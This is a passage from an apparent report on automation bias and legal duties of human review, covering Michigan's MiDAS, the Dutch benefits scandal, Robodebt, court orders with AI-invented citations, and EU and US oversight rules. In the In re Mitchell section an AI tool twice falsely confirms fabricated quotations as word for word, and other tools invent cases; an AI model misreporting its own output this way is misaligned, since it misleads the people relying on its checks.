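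The assumed error rate of 10% is an illustration, because the Polish profiles had no agreed right answer. By law, the profile was supposed to match the help a person received to their needs. But internal ministry documents show that officials adjusted the formula to put 60% of unemployed people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. They did not test whether the groups reflected people's needs or their chances of finding work.

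In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 70% in the second profile and 15% in each of the others. It estimated that the adjustment would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. If the profiles were meant to reflect individual needs, at least one of the two classifications must have been wrong for each person whose profile changed, because their circumstances had not changed. A counsellor who accepted the software's result both before and after the adjustment would have recorded no override.

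## Cases in which errors passed human review

The Polish records show how rarely counsellors changed a result, but not how many wrong results they left uncorrected. Investigations after a failure can sometimes show this, because a court or the agency has established what the right decision was. They can also show whether anyone reviewed the output. Errors in decisions that software issued by itself are not automation bias, because there was no official to defer to the software.

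### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency issued fraud findings both with and without human involvement. In October 2013, it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare claimants' records with employers' and flag discrepancies as possible fraud. A federal appeals court described the allegations against the system in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019). In some cases, the software spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for the first half and claimed benefits for the second seemed to have hidden income. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer in time, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

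In 2017 the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts quote an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 fully automated findings.

Human involvement seems to have halved the error rate, but the table cannot show how many errors staff caught, because it includes only people whom the agency found guilty, not those whom staff cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong before staff saw them, and staff upheld all 15 sound ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have let through about 12 of the 85 wrong accusations, which means they caught 86%. But staff may have received stronger cases. If only 50 of every 100 accusations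 were wrong, and staff again upheld all the sound ones, the same 44% would mean that they let through about 39 of the 50 wrong ones and caught only about 21%.

Even on the more favourable assumption, about 9,900 people received a wrong fraud finding in which an employee played some part. "Some human involvement" could mean a careful investigation or a brief look at the screen, so the figure does not show that those employees deferred to the software.

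For the other 40,195 findings, only the claimant could have caught an error before the agency acted, and many learned of the accusation when the state took their money. The pattern emerged as claimants and their lawyers challenged the findings and brought a federal lawsuit in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate suit.

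### What Dutch officials saw of the risk score

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a self-learning model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials manually checked the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation of why the scores were high. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so a foreign parent could come under suspicion partly for being foreign without the official knowing it.

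An official who sees only that a case is rated high-risk can't judge whether the reason for the rating is good. She can still examine the application, but she starts out believing that something is wrong with it, and when a form has many requirements, she will often find a fault.

The outcome depended more on the law than on the score. The parliamentary inquiry's *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) describes an "all-or-nothing" approach to repayment. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. An official could therefore check the documents correctly, independently conclude that a payment was missing, and still ruin the family financially. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents and stopped their benefits because it suspected their childminding agency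 of fraud, regardless of how the model scored their applications.

The scandal is therefore weaker evidence of automation bias than is commonly thought. The model helped choose whom to investigate, and its secrecy made discriminatory choices hard to notice. But nobody has shown how many parents would have kept their benefits if officials had judged the same files without a score.

Several people could have stopped the harm, and some tried. Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in 2017 that it had acted unlawfully in one of the group investigations, but her managers did not act. The national ombudsman criticised the same investigation that year. Judges who heard parents' appeals accepted the all-or-nothing rule, and the highest administrative court did not abandon it until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the families, two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and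 RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the affair until it became a national scandal.

By then, suspicions had spread beyond childcare benefits. The tax authority kept a separate list of possible fraudsters, the Fraud Signalling Facility, which held data on about 270,000 people. Staff across the authority could consult it, and the authority shared information from it with other public bodies. The Dutch data protection regulator found that some entries were wrong or out of date, and fined the authority €3.7 million in 2022. An official who found someone on the list might take the entry as independent support for her own suspicion, even though it could repeat the same unproven suspicion from another office.

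### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the government had largely removed the human investigation that used to take place before it raised a debt. This was the scheme's main failure, and it differs from that of the Dutch scandal, although the two are often cited together.

The welfare agency had long compared the income that people reported every two weeks with annual figures from the tax office. Before Robodebt, a mismatch gave a compliance officer reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency asked the recipient to explain it. If recipients did not, or could not find payslips that might be years old, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

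Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight in which she claimed benefits. An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

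The government demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people on this unlawful basis. The arithmetic worked as designed, so junior staff could have saved individual recipients by checking the output more closely, but they could not have corrected the scheme. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaged income would be inconsistent with the law. Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the agency was raising false debts. The Royal Commission's findings about these warnings concern officials who knew of a problem and carried on, which is a failure of honesty and management rather than vigilance.

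Appeals also failed to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme. In March 2017, Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government did not challenge rulings of this kind in a higher tier of the tribunal, which would have published its decision. The ruling protected only the recipient in that case, and other recipients continued to receive demands calculated in the same way. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient named Amato.

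### Two withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued orders containing material that staff had obtained from AI tools. Both judges later explained what happened in letters prompted by questions from Senator Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

On 30 June, Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers banned such use, but only by word of mouth. He withdrew the opinion after 22 days, when the defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors in a letter.

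On 20 July, Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to draw together public information from the case file. An appeals court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that it did not contain, and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026). The state's lawyers asked for clarification two days after the order, and Wingate replaced it the next day.

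Both judges say their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation checks, but that in each case someone filed an early draft by mistake before that review. If so, the intern and the clerk may have trusted a tool too much, but the later reviewers did not defer to it, because they never reviewed the draft. Even with good reviewers, the review process is a weak safeguard if staff can skip it by accident.

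Neither judge explained in his letter why an unreviewed draft could reach the public record in his name, or described what he himself had read. The letters also share an unusual amount of wording, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The judges wrote to the same official a day apart, so the letters may not be fully independent accounts.

The New Jersey intern's secrecy about using AI would have made even a proper review harder. A reviewer who believes that a person found and read the cited cases will look for a person's mistakes, such as a wrong page number or an overstated conclusion, and may not check whether the quotations exist. Goddard, a federal magistrate judge who trains colleagues to use AI, said in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that some students learn to write with these tools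 before they arrive and may assume that a judge's chambers allow them.

### The error that survived correction

The replacement order in Mississippi is better evidence of failed review than the original, because Wingate's chambers knew by 23 July that the first version contained fabrications. The corrected version still cited a nonexistent case from another federal appeals court. Mississippi Today, a local news outlet, questioned the citation that month.

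Looking up one citation takes a minute or two. Chambers may have corrected only the problems that the state's lawyers had listed. If so, this was an error of omission, in which chambers relied on the lawyers' motion as a reviewer might rely on a search tool's list, and missed what it left out. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft independently and attach a printed copy of each case it cites. This should catch invented precedents, because a clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist, but it would not catch a relevant precedent that the draft leaves out.

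Wingate later issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law, and the state appealed. At the hearing, an appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. The majority relied on both the fabrications and what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

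Much of the harm fell on the plaintiffs, who had not written the faulty orders. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the state can enforce the law again while the case proceeds. Fifteen months after the first order, the plaintiffs had to start persuading a new judge.

### Invented cases from lawyers

False citations can also reach a ruling through the parties. In Shahid v. Esaam, a Georgia woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce because she had not received proper notice of it. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Her former husband's lawyer had prepared the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American trial courts.

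At least three people could have looked up the cases before the order took effect: the lawyer, the judge and anyone on the judge's staff. The woman's side found the problem on appeal. The lawyer then filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, including one in support of a request that she pay the husband's legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. (ABA Journal describes the court as overturning a divorce decree, but it overturned the refusal to reopen the divorce.)

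The appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used AI but did not establish it. Even if she had, the trial judge may not have known, in which case he was deferring to a lawyer rather than a machine, though the effect on the woman was the same. The judge approved a finished text from someone with an interest in the outcome, and approving it took much less work than writing a different one. The Los Angeles court that approved debt buyers' defective paperwork had the same weakness without any AI.

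In India, a company law tribunal cited non-existent precedents in a ruling on the insolvency of Essel Infraprojects, and the appellate tribunal upheld the ruling without catching the error. The Supreme Court set both decisions aside on 2 July 2026, according to Thyagarajan in *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT judgment for relying on hallucinated AI-generated citations*. The appellate tribunal had more authority than the first, but it was reviewing a decision that already looked well supported. A second review adds little if the reviewer does not check the sources cited in the first decision.

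The Indian court also held that a decision relying on invented material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. This rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, and spares an appeals court from guessing what influenced the judge. But it can also void a correct judgment over a citation that didn't affect the result, and the winning party may then have to litigate the whole case again.

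### The second AI tool in In re Mitchell

Mitchell, a California patent lawyer, tried to have his work checked. He represented a maker of firearm accessories in a patent dispute and had to propose meanings for ten disputed terms, each supported by the patents or the record of their examination. He uploaded those documents to an AI tool and asked it for supporting quotations.

At a hearing in April 2025, reported in Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, Mitchell described three checks. He twice asked the tool to confirm that the quotations were word for word, and it did both times. He then gave the results to a second AI tool, which missed the errors and, in his words, "compounded the problem." Two of the 22 citations to the patents' written descriptions were real, and all 26 citations to the examination record were false.

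Only two of the 48 citations were genuine, so Mitchell could have discovered the problem by looking up any three. The opposing lawyer found it by reading the documents, then asked colleagues to confirm that he was not misreading them. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 the US patent office published an order reprimanding Mitchell, its first disciplinary order over AI-generated errors.

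Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, also notes the second tool's failure. Two language models may share a weakness, particularly if both judge whether a quotation seems plausible instead of searching for it. An ordinary text search, like the one in the Los Angeles court's assistant, would have rejected nearly everything in Mitchell's chart.

The three earlier approvals may also have made him more confident that there were no errors, although none of the people who gave them had opened the documents.

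### Keeping errors out of later cases

Judges' errors can spread further than lawyers' because other people rely on rulings. Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told ABA Journal, "When judges do it, it becomes the law," though that is literally true only of some courts. A ruling by an American federal trial judge does not bind other judges, but lawyers still cite such rulings, and a judge with little time may follow one. If the ruling misstates an earlier case, a reader who trusts it will repeat the misstatement and cite a real judge as the source. Anyone who checks only whether the cited ruling exists will then miss the error.

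Neals and Wingate both said they removed the faulty orders from public view because of this danger. Removal also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. When the state asked Wingate to restore his original order to the record, he refused and called its errors "clerical." The appeals court could read the original because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion, which the court called lucky. A court could avoid both problems by leaving the faulty order in the record with a prominent notice that it has no effect.

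Databases that copied an order before the court withdrew it are harder to correct. A search tool or language model that draws on an old copy may present the order as good law, without the notice that appears on the court's own record.

### Errors that nobody counts

These cases show that serious errors can pass review, but not how often they do. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew "anecdotally" of judges taking action over suspected AI use in court filings but did not systematically track it nationally. That statement concerns filings by lawyers and litigants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* takes it to mean that the office also keeps no statistics on withdrawn opinions, but the letter does not mention such statistics.

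Private lists fill some of the gap. Charlotin, a French lawyer, had recorded 808 American cases involving AI-generated falsehoods by March 2026, according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. In Britain, the count in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. But such lists can include false citations that a judge caught in a lawyer's filing, where review worked, as well as those that a judge repeated. A growing total could mean that people make more errors, that they use AI more, or that opposing parties have learned to check.

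Calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many errors reviewers stopped before a ruling came out, and these errors rarely become public. One federal judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases the memo cited were fake. Because she had her own research, the fake citations did no harm, and a list of failures would not include them.

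The errors that surface are also the easiest to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a cited case does not exist. It takes much longer to show that a summary gives undue weight to one witness or that a draft omits the losing side's best argument, and the judge may answer that she saw the case differently. Most of the known cases also involved an opponent who had a lawyer and a reason to read closely. People who lose benefits claims without a lawyer have the same reason, but often can't check a decision that closely. The Volokh Conspiracy advises losing parties to check the citations in any ruling against them, since that costs less than an appeal. This is sound advice for catching invented cases but helps little with subtler errors.

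A case report also cannot show that AI made a court less accurate overall. Judges and clerks misquoted cases before these tools existed, and nobody has compared error rates in random samples of rulings written with and without them.

### How many judges use AI

Surveys give some idea of how many rulings could be at risk. The most careful American survey is the one that Rodriguez, the Texas judge, co-authored. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, sent questions to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. Among those who replied:

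- 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so daily or weekly.
- 30% used AI for legal research.
- 1.8%, or two judges, used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.
- 20.4% formally banned AI in their chambers, and 24.1% had no official policy.

With so few replies, the first figure could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction by chance alone, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less willing to answer. Fifteen judges also gave conflicting answers, reporting that they used particular tools at least rarely but saying in response to another question that they did not use AI in their work. Some may not think of an AI feature in a familiar legal database as AI.

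The low figure for drafting is only partly reassuring. In both withdrawn orders, a member of staff had used the tool. Judges reported that their staff used AI somewhat more than they did themselves, and 39.8% said others in chambers used it for legal research. Some did not know whether their staff used it. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than to overestimate it. Neals's intern also went wrong while doing research, so this kind of error can still occur when a judge forbids AI drafting but allows AI research.

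Surveys of enthusiasts give much higher figures. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that every judge in a National Center for State Courts study used generative AI, but the centre had sought out early adopters.

The newest figures come from Brazil, where judges' use of AI has risen sharply. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports data from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, showing that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use AI. A losing party in most of these courts therefore cannot tell from the ruling whether to look for AI errors, and an auditor comparing rulings written with and without AI would first have to ask the judges which were which.

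## Legal duties of human review and the safeguards that have been tested

Many laws require a person to review an AI tool's output, so someone who suspects that an official merely signed off on it may be able to challenge the decision. Most of these laws ensure that the reviewer can reject the output but set no standard for how many errors she should catch.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions automation bias by name in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name any cognitive bias. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many tools that authorities use to assess benefit and asylum claims, and that judges use to research the law or apply it to a case. Patent examination is not on the Act's high-risk list.

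The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that supplies it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

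Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force six days earlier and postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, asylum and courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that adopts a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

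Awareness of automation bias may not prevent many errors on its own. In Skitka's experiment with pairs and individuals, training some participants about the bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. An adjudicator who knows about the bias may question a recommendation to deny a claim, but knowing about it will not help her notice that a search tool has missed a letter on page 612.

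Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do great harm.

### Whether anyone can prove a breach

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an on-screen warning is not enough to meet the requirement to make reviewers aware of automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They doubt, however, that anyone could easily prove that oversight was ineffective. A single bad decision would not prove it, since the official might have made the same mistake without the tool, and re-enacting a series of decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

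They expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions in which officials worked. Time stamps, for example, might show that an official approved a long file within seconds. The four-minute interviews in the Polish job centres would have been good evidence that counsellors had too little time, but not that they would have chosen different profiles if they had had more time.

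It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool that selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is too low if the provider has promised at least 80%. Yet a reviewer might consider the process fair, and selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. They add that only another legal procedure can test whether a court's decision is correct. That is true of a judgment as a whole, but many errors AI tools make are easier to check, such as a quotation that does not appear in the cited case.

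The Act also divides responsibility in a way that does not match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the agency sets caseloads and deadlines. Article 14 places the awareness duty only on the provider. Under Article 26, the agency must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include addressing the causes of automation bias that the agency controls, but courts cannot test their reading until the rules apply. Companies can face large fines for a breach, but each EU country decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined.

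Some tools may be exempt from these duties. A provider can itself decide that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that summarises asylum interviews might qualify, even though a summary can change what a caseworker reads. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming this exemption.

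Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers could try to comply by encouraging reviewers to override the tool more often, which can easily do more harm than good if the tool is accurate. They therefore want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion, rather than to automation bias alone.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public agency would usually need to rely on the last exception.

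A Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruling about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, made it riskier for an agency to assume that Article 22 does not apply once an official has signed the decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, but it would not disclose how it weighted the different factors, and it maintained that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

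In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The court described such a score as playing "a determining role". It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated it, would not have to explain it, having not made the decision.

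The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and it set no percentage for what counts as drawing strongly on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. Since the finding concerned only poor scores, officials could draw strongly on a tool's unfavourable results even if they often ignore its favourable ones, and an average override rate would hide this.

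It is less certain how far the judgment applies to public offices. SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, whereas an agency may run its own tool and could be asked to explain it. It would also be hard to establish how much officials rely on a score, because they may agree with it for their own reasons, as the Dane County judge often did with PSA recommendations she never saw. Still, Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an agency could meet all its duties under the AI Act and still breach Article 22, because the CJEU considered how the whole decision was made, not just who was formally responsible.

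Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected in March 2026 to a European Commission proposal to stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text that EU governments were discussing appeared to drop that change. Britain has already rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which the test is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The Home Office's asylum pilots did not settle whether decisions had such involvement.

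### Federal agencies in the United States

A memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 sets minimum rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is used, for example, to decide on important federal benefits or to assess risk in asylum and immigration cases. Having a human reviewer does not exempt a tool from these rules.

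Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and have someone outside the development team review an assessment of its effects. It must then monitor the tool, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". These rules do not expressly require an agency to measure how many of the tool's errors its staff catch. Agencies can waive individual requirements, and small pilots are exempt.

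Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses. The State Department's list gave no established appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency had relabelled some tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the rules. The Department of Commerce (which includes the patent office) and the Department of Homeland Security (which handles many immigration cases) had neither replied nor published an update that month.

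The words "principal basis" raise the same difficulty as "draws strongly". An agency could argue that a tool for searching medical files is never the basis of a decision, because the adjudicator relies on the records the tool finds. But the tool may determine which records those are.

### Loomis and the courts' own rules

The memorandum does not cover courts. The best-known American ruling on risk scores in sentencing is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and received six years in prison. The sentencing judge had referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the scores was unfair because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge their accuracy.

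The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the tool. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes the scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias.

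These limits are hard to enforce because a judge can nearly always find independent reasons in a criminal record to justify a sentence, whether or not the score influenced her. In Loomis's case, the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody could check this. The *Harvard Law Review* (2017) doubted that the written warnings would make judges more sceptical, since they do not indicate how serious the criticisms of the tool are and most judges cannot evaluate such a tool themselves.

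Guidance on generative AI similarly makes individual judges responsible. The US federal courts issued interim guidance at the end of July 2025, days after the second of the two orders that judges withdrew that summer. It advises judges and staff to verify AI output independently, cautions against delegating case decisions to AI, and leaves detailed policies to each court. In England and Wales, guidance first issued in 2023 and revised in 2025 makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It describes AI as potentially useful for summarising text but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges there generally do not have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so the losing party may be unable to find out whether AI was used.

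### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that they do more harm than good in their present form. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them assign people a task that research suggests they cannot perform. People struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and often override it in the wrong cases.

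His other objection is that the promise of human oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. A legislature that would refuse to let a secret formula set prison sentences may allow it to "inform" a judge. If the formula causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge for not correcting it, even though they chose the tool.

Before using a tool, agencies would have to show, under Green's proposal, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case for the tool, and a democratic body would have to approve it. The federal memorandum requires some of the same preparation, but no public approval and no proof that reviewers can do their job.

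The law students in the Los Angeles trial corrected most of their AI assistant's errors, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Most of the research available to Green in 2022 concerned predictions, which nobody can check at the time of the decision. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The agencies in the earlier sections presented human review as a safeguard, but hardly any had measured whether their reviewers caught mistakes.

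### What review offers besides accuracy

Some defenders of human review argue that Green judges it by only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles that a person can have in an automated system. Besides correcting errors, the person may give reasons for a decision, treat those affected with respect, or be accountable for the result. They agree with Green that lawmakers often add a human without deciding which role that person should have.

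Appeals are probably the best example of a safeguard that brings in new information. A reviewer who approves decisions in advance sees what the tool shows her, whereas the person affected can add something new on appeal. A warehouse worker, for example, knows what her surgeon wrote and can direct the appeal judge to page 612. Suppose 45 wrong decisions get past the first reviewer, of which 30 are refusals and 15 are approvals. If ten of the 30 people refused appeal and eight succeed, appeals correct more errors than a reviewer who caught five. But 37 wrong decisions remain, including all 15 approvals, because nobody appeals those.

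Requiring officials to give reasons can also help, since a claimant cannot contest an unexplained score. This works only if the stated reasons are the ones the official relied on. A drafting tool can produce pages of plausible reasons for a decision the official never thought through, and the claimant will then spend her appeal answering arguments that played no part in it.

Responsibility is a weaker justification for human review when the official has no real control. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker with four minutes per file cannot fairly be held responsible for errors in it, but the managers who set that limit could be. Holding them responsible would also give them a reason to find out how well their reviewers perform.

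### Which safeguards have evidence

An agency that wanted to show that its reviewers catch errors could choose among several safeguards. However, most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from tests on people who are not officials.

| Safeguard | Participants in the main tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Laypeople judging fictional defendants | Most of the time the tool would save |
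| A forced pause or extra step | Laypeople choosing ingredients | A short delay, and users dislike it |
| Evidence that reviewers can check | Laypeople and law students | Building links to the original records |
| Accountability | Students and professional pilots | Supervisors' time |
| Blind second review | Fingerprint examiners, without AI advice | A second full examination |
| Planted errors | Fingerprint examiners using an automated search | Preparing cases and keeping them out of real decisions |

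### Judging before seeing the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge a series of criminal defendants. Participants saw a supposed AI system's assessment either before or after making their own judgments. In two experiments, wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when the assessments came first. The participants were not judges and had no backlog to clear, but the finding supports the Texas judge's practice of deciding a case before asking AI for a draft.

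Deciding before seeing the AI's output could also make officials give their own view too much weight, as people did in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. An agency that adopted this safeguard would need to check whether its keep rate fell.

The main objection to having officials reach their own view before they see the tool's output is that it takes too long. Suppose a file takes 60 minutes without the tool and 40 minutes with it. If an official reaches her own view first and then spends five minutes on the tool's output, the file takes 65 minutes, so the agency would save time by not using the tool. But if she does this in a randomly chosen tenth of her cases, the average is 42.5 minutes. The agency keeps most of the time saved, and her first judgments show how she decides without help.

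### A pause or an extra step

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. They asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation.

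Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least useful to the reviewers who most need them. In an office, staff might learn to answer emails when a design makes them wait.

However, a 30-second wait adds little time to each decision. At the Los Angeles court, it would add 250 hours a year across 30,000 requests, which is an eighth of the time staff now spend on them. An agency could also require one sentence of evidence for every decision, rather than only for overrides as Poland's job centres did, though staff might soon fall back on stock phrases.

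### Evidence that reviewers can check

Many developers have tried to reduce over-reliance by making AI explain its answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) reviews this work and argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze does this, because following it is much quicker than solving the maze. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used such mazes in five studies with 731 people and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made checking easier.

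Most explanations of risk scores fail this test. A judge may learn that a defendant's score is high because he missed two earlier hearings, but she can't tell from that whether he will miss the next one.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separately tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people who answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

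An agency buying a drafting tool should therefore prioritize links to the original page, as in the Los Angeles court's assistant, over fluent explanations. But links take extra work to build, and they do not show when the draft has left out a document.

### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a flight simulator to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid. In an earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues (1998), telling them that they were accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because they already expect to answer for their actions. But pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked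 it more often and made fewer errors.

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a way to test whether accountability reduces selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. They repeat their Dutch school-board experiment, but tell a randomly chosen group before the decision that they will be held accountable for it and have to justify it.

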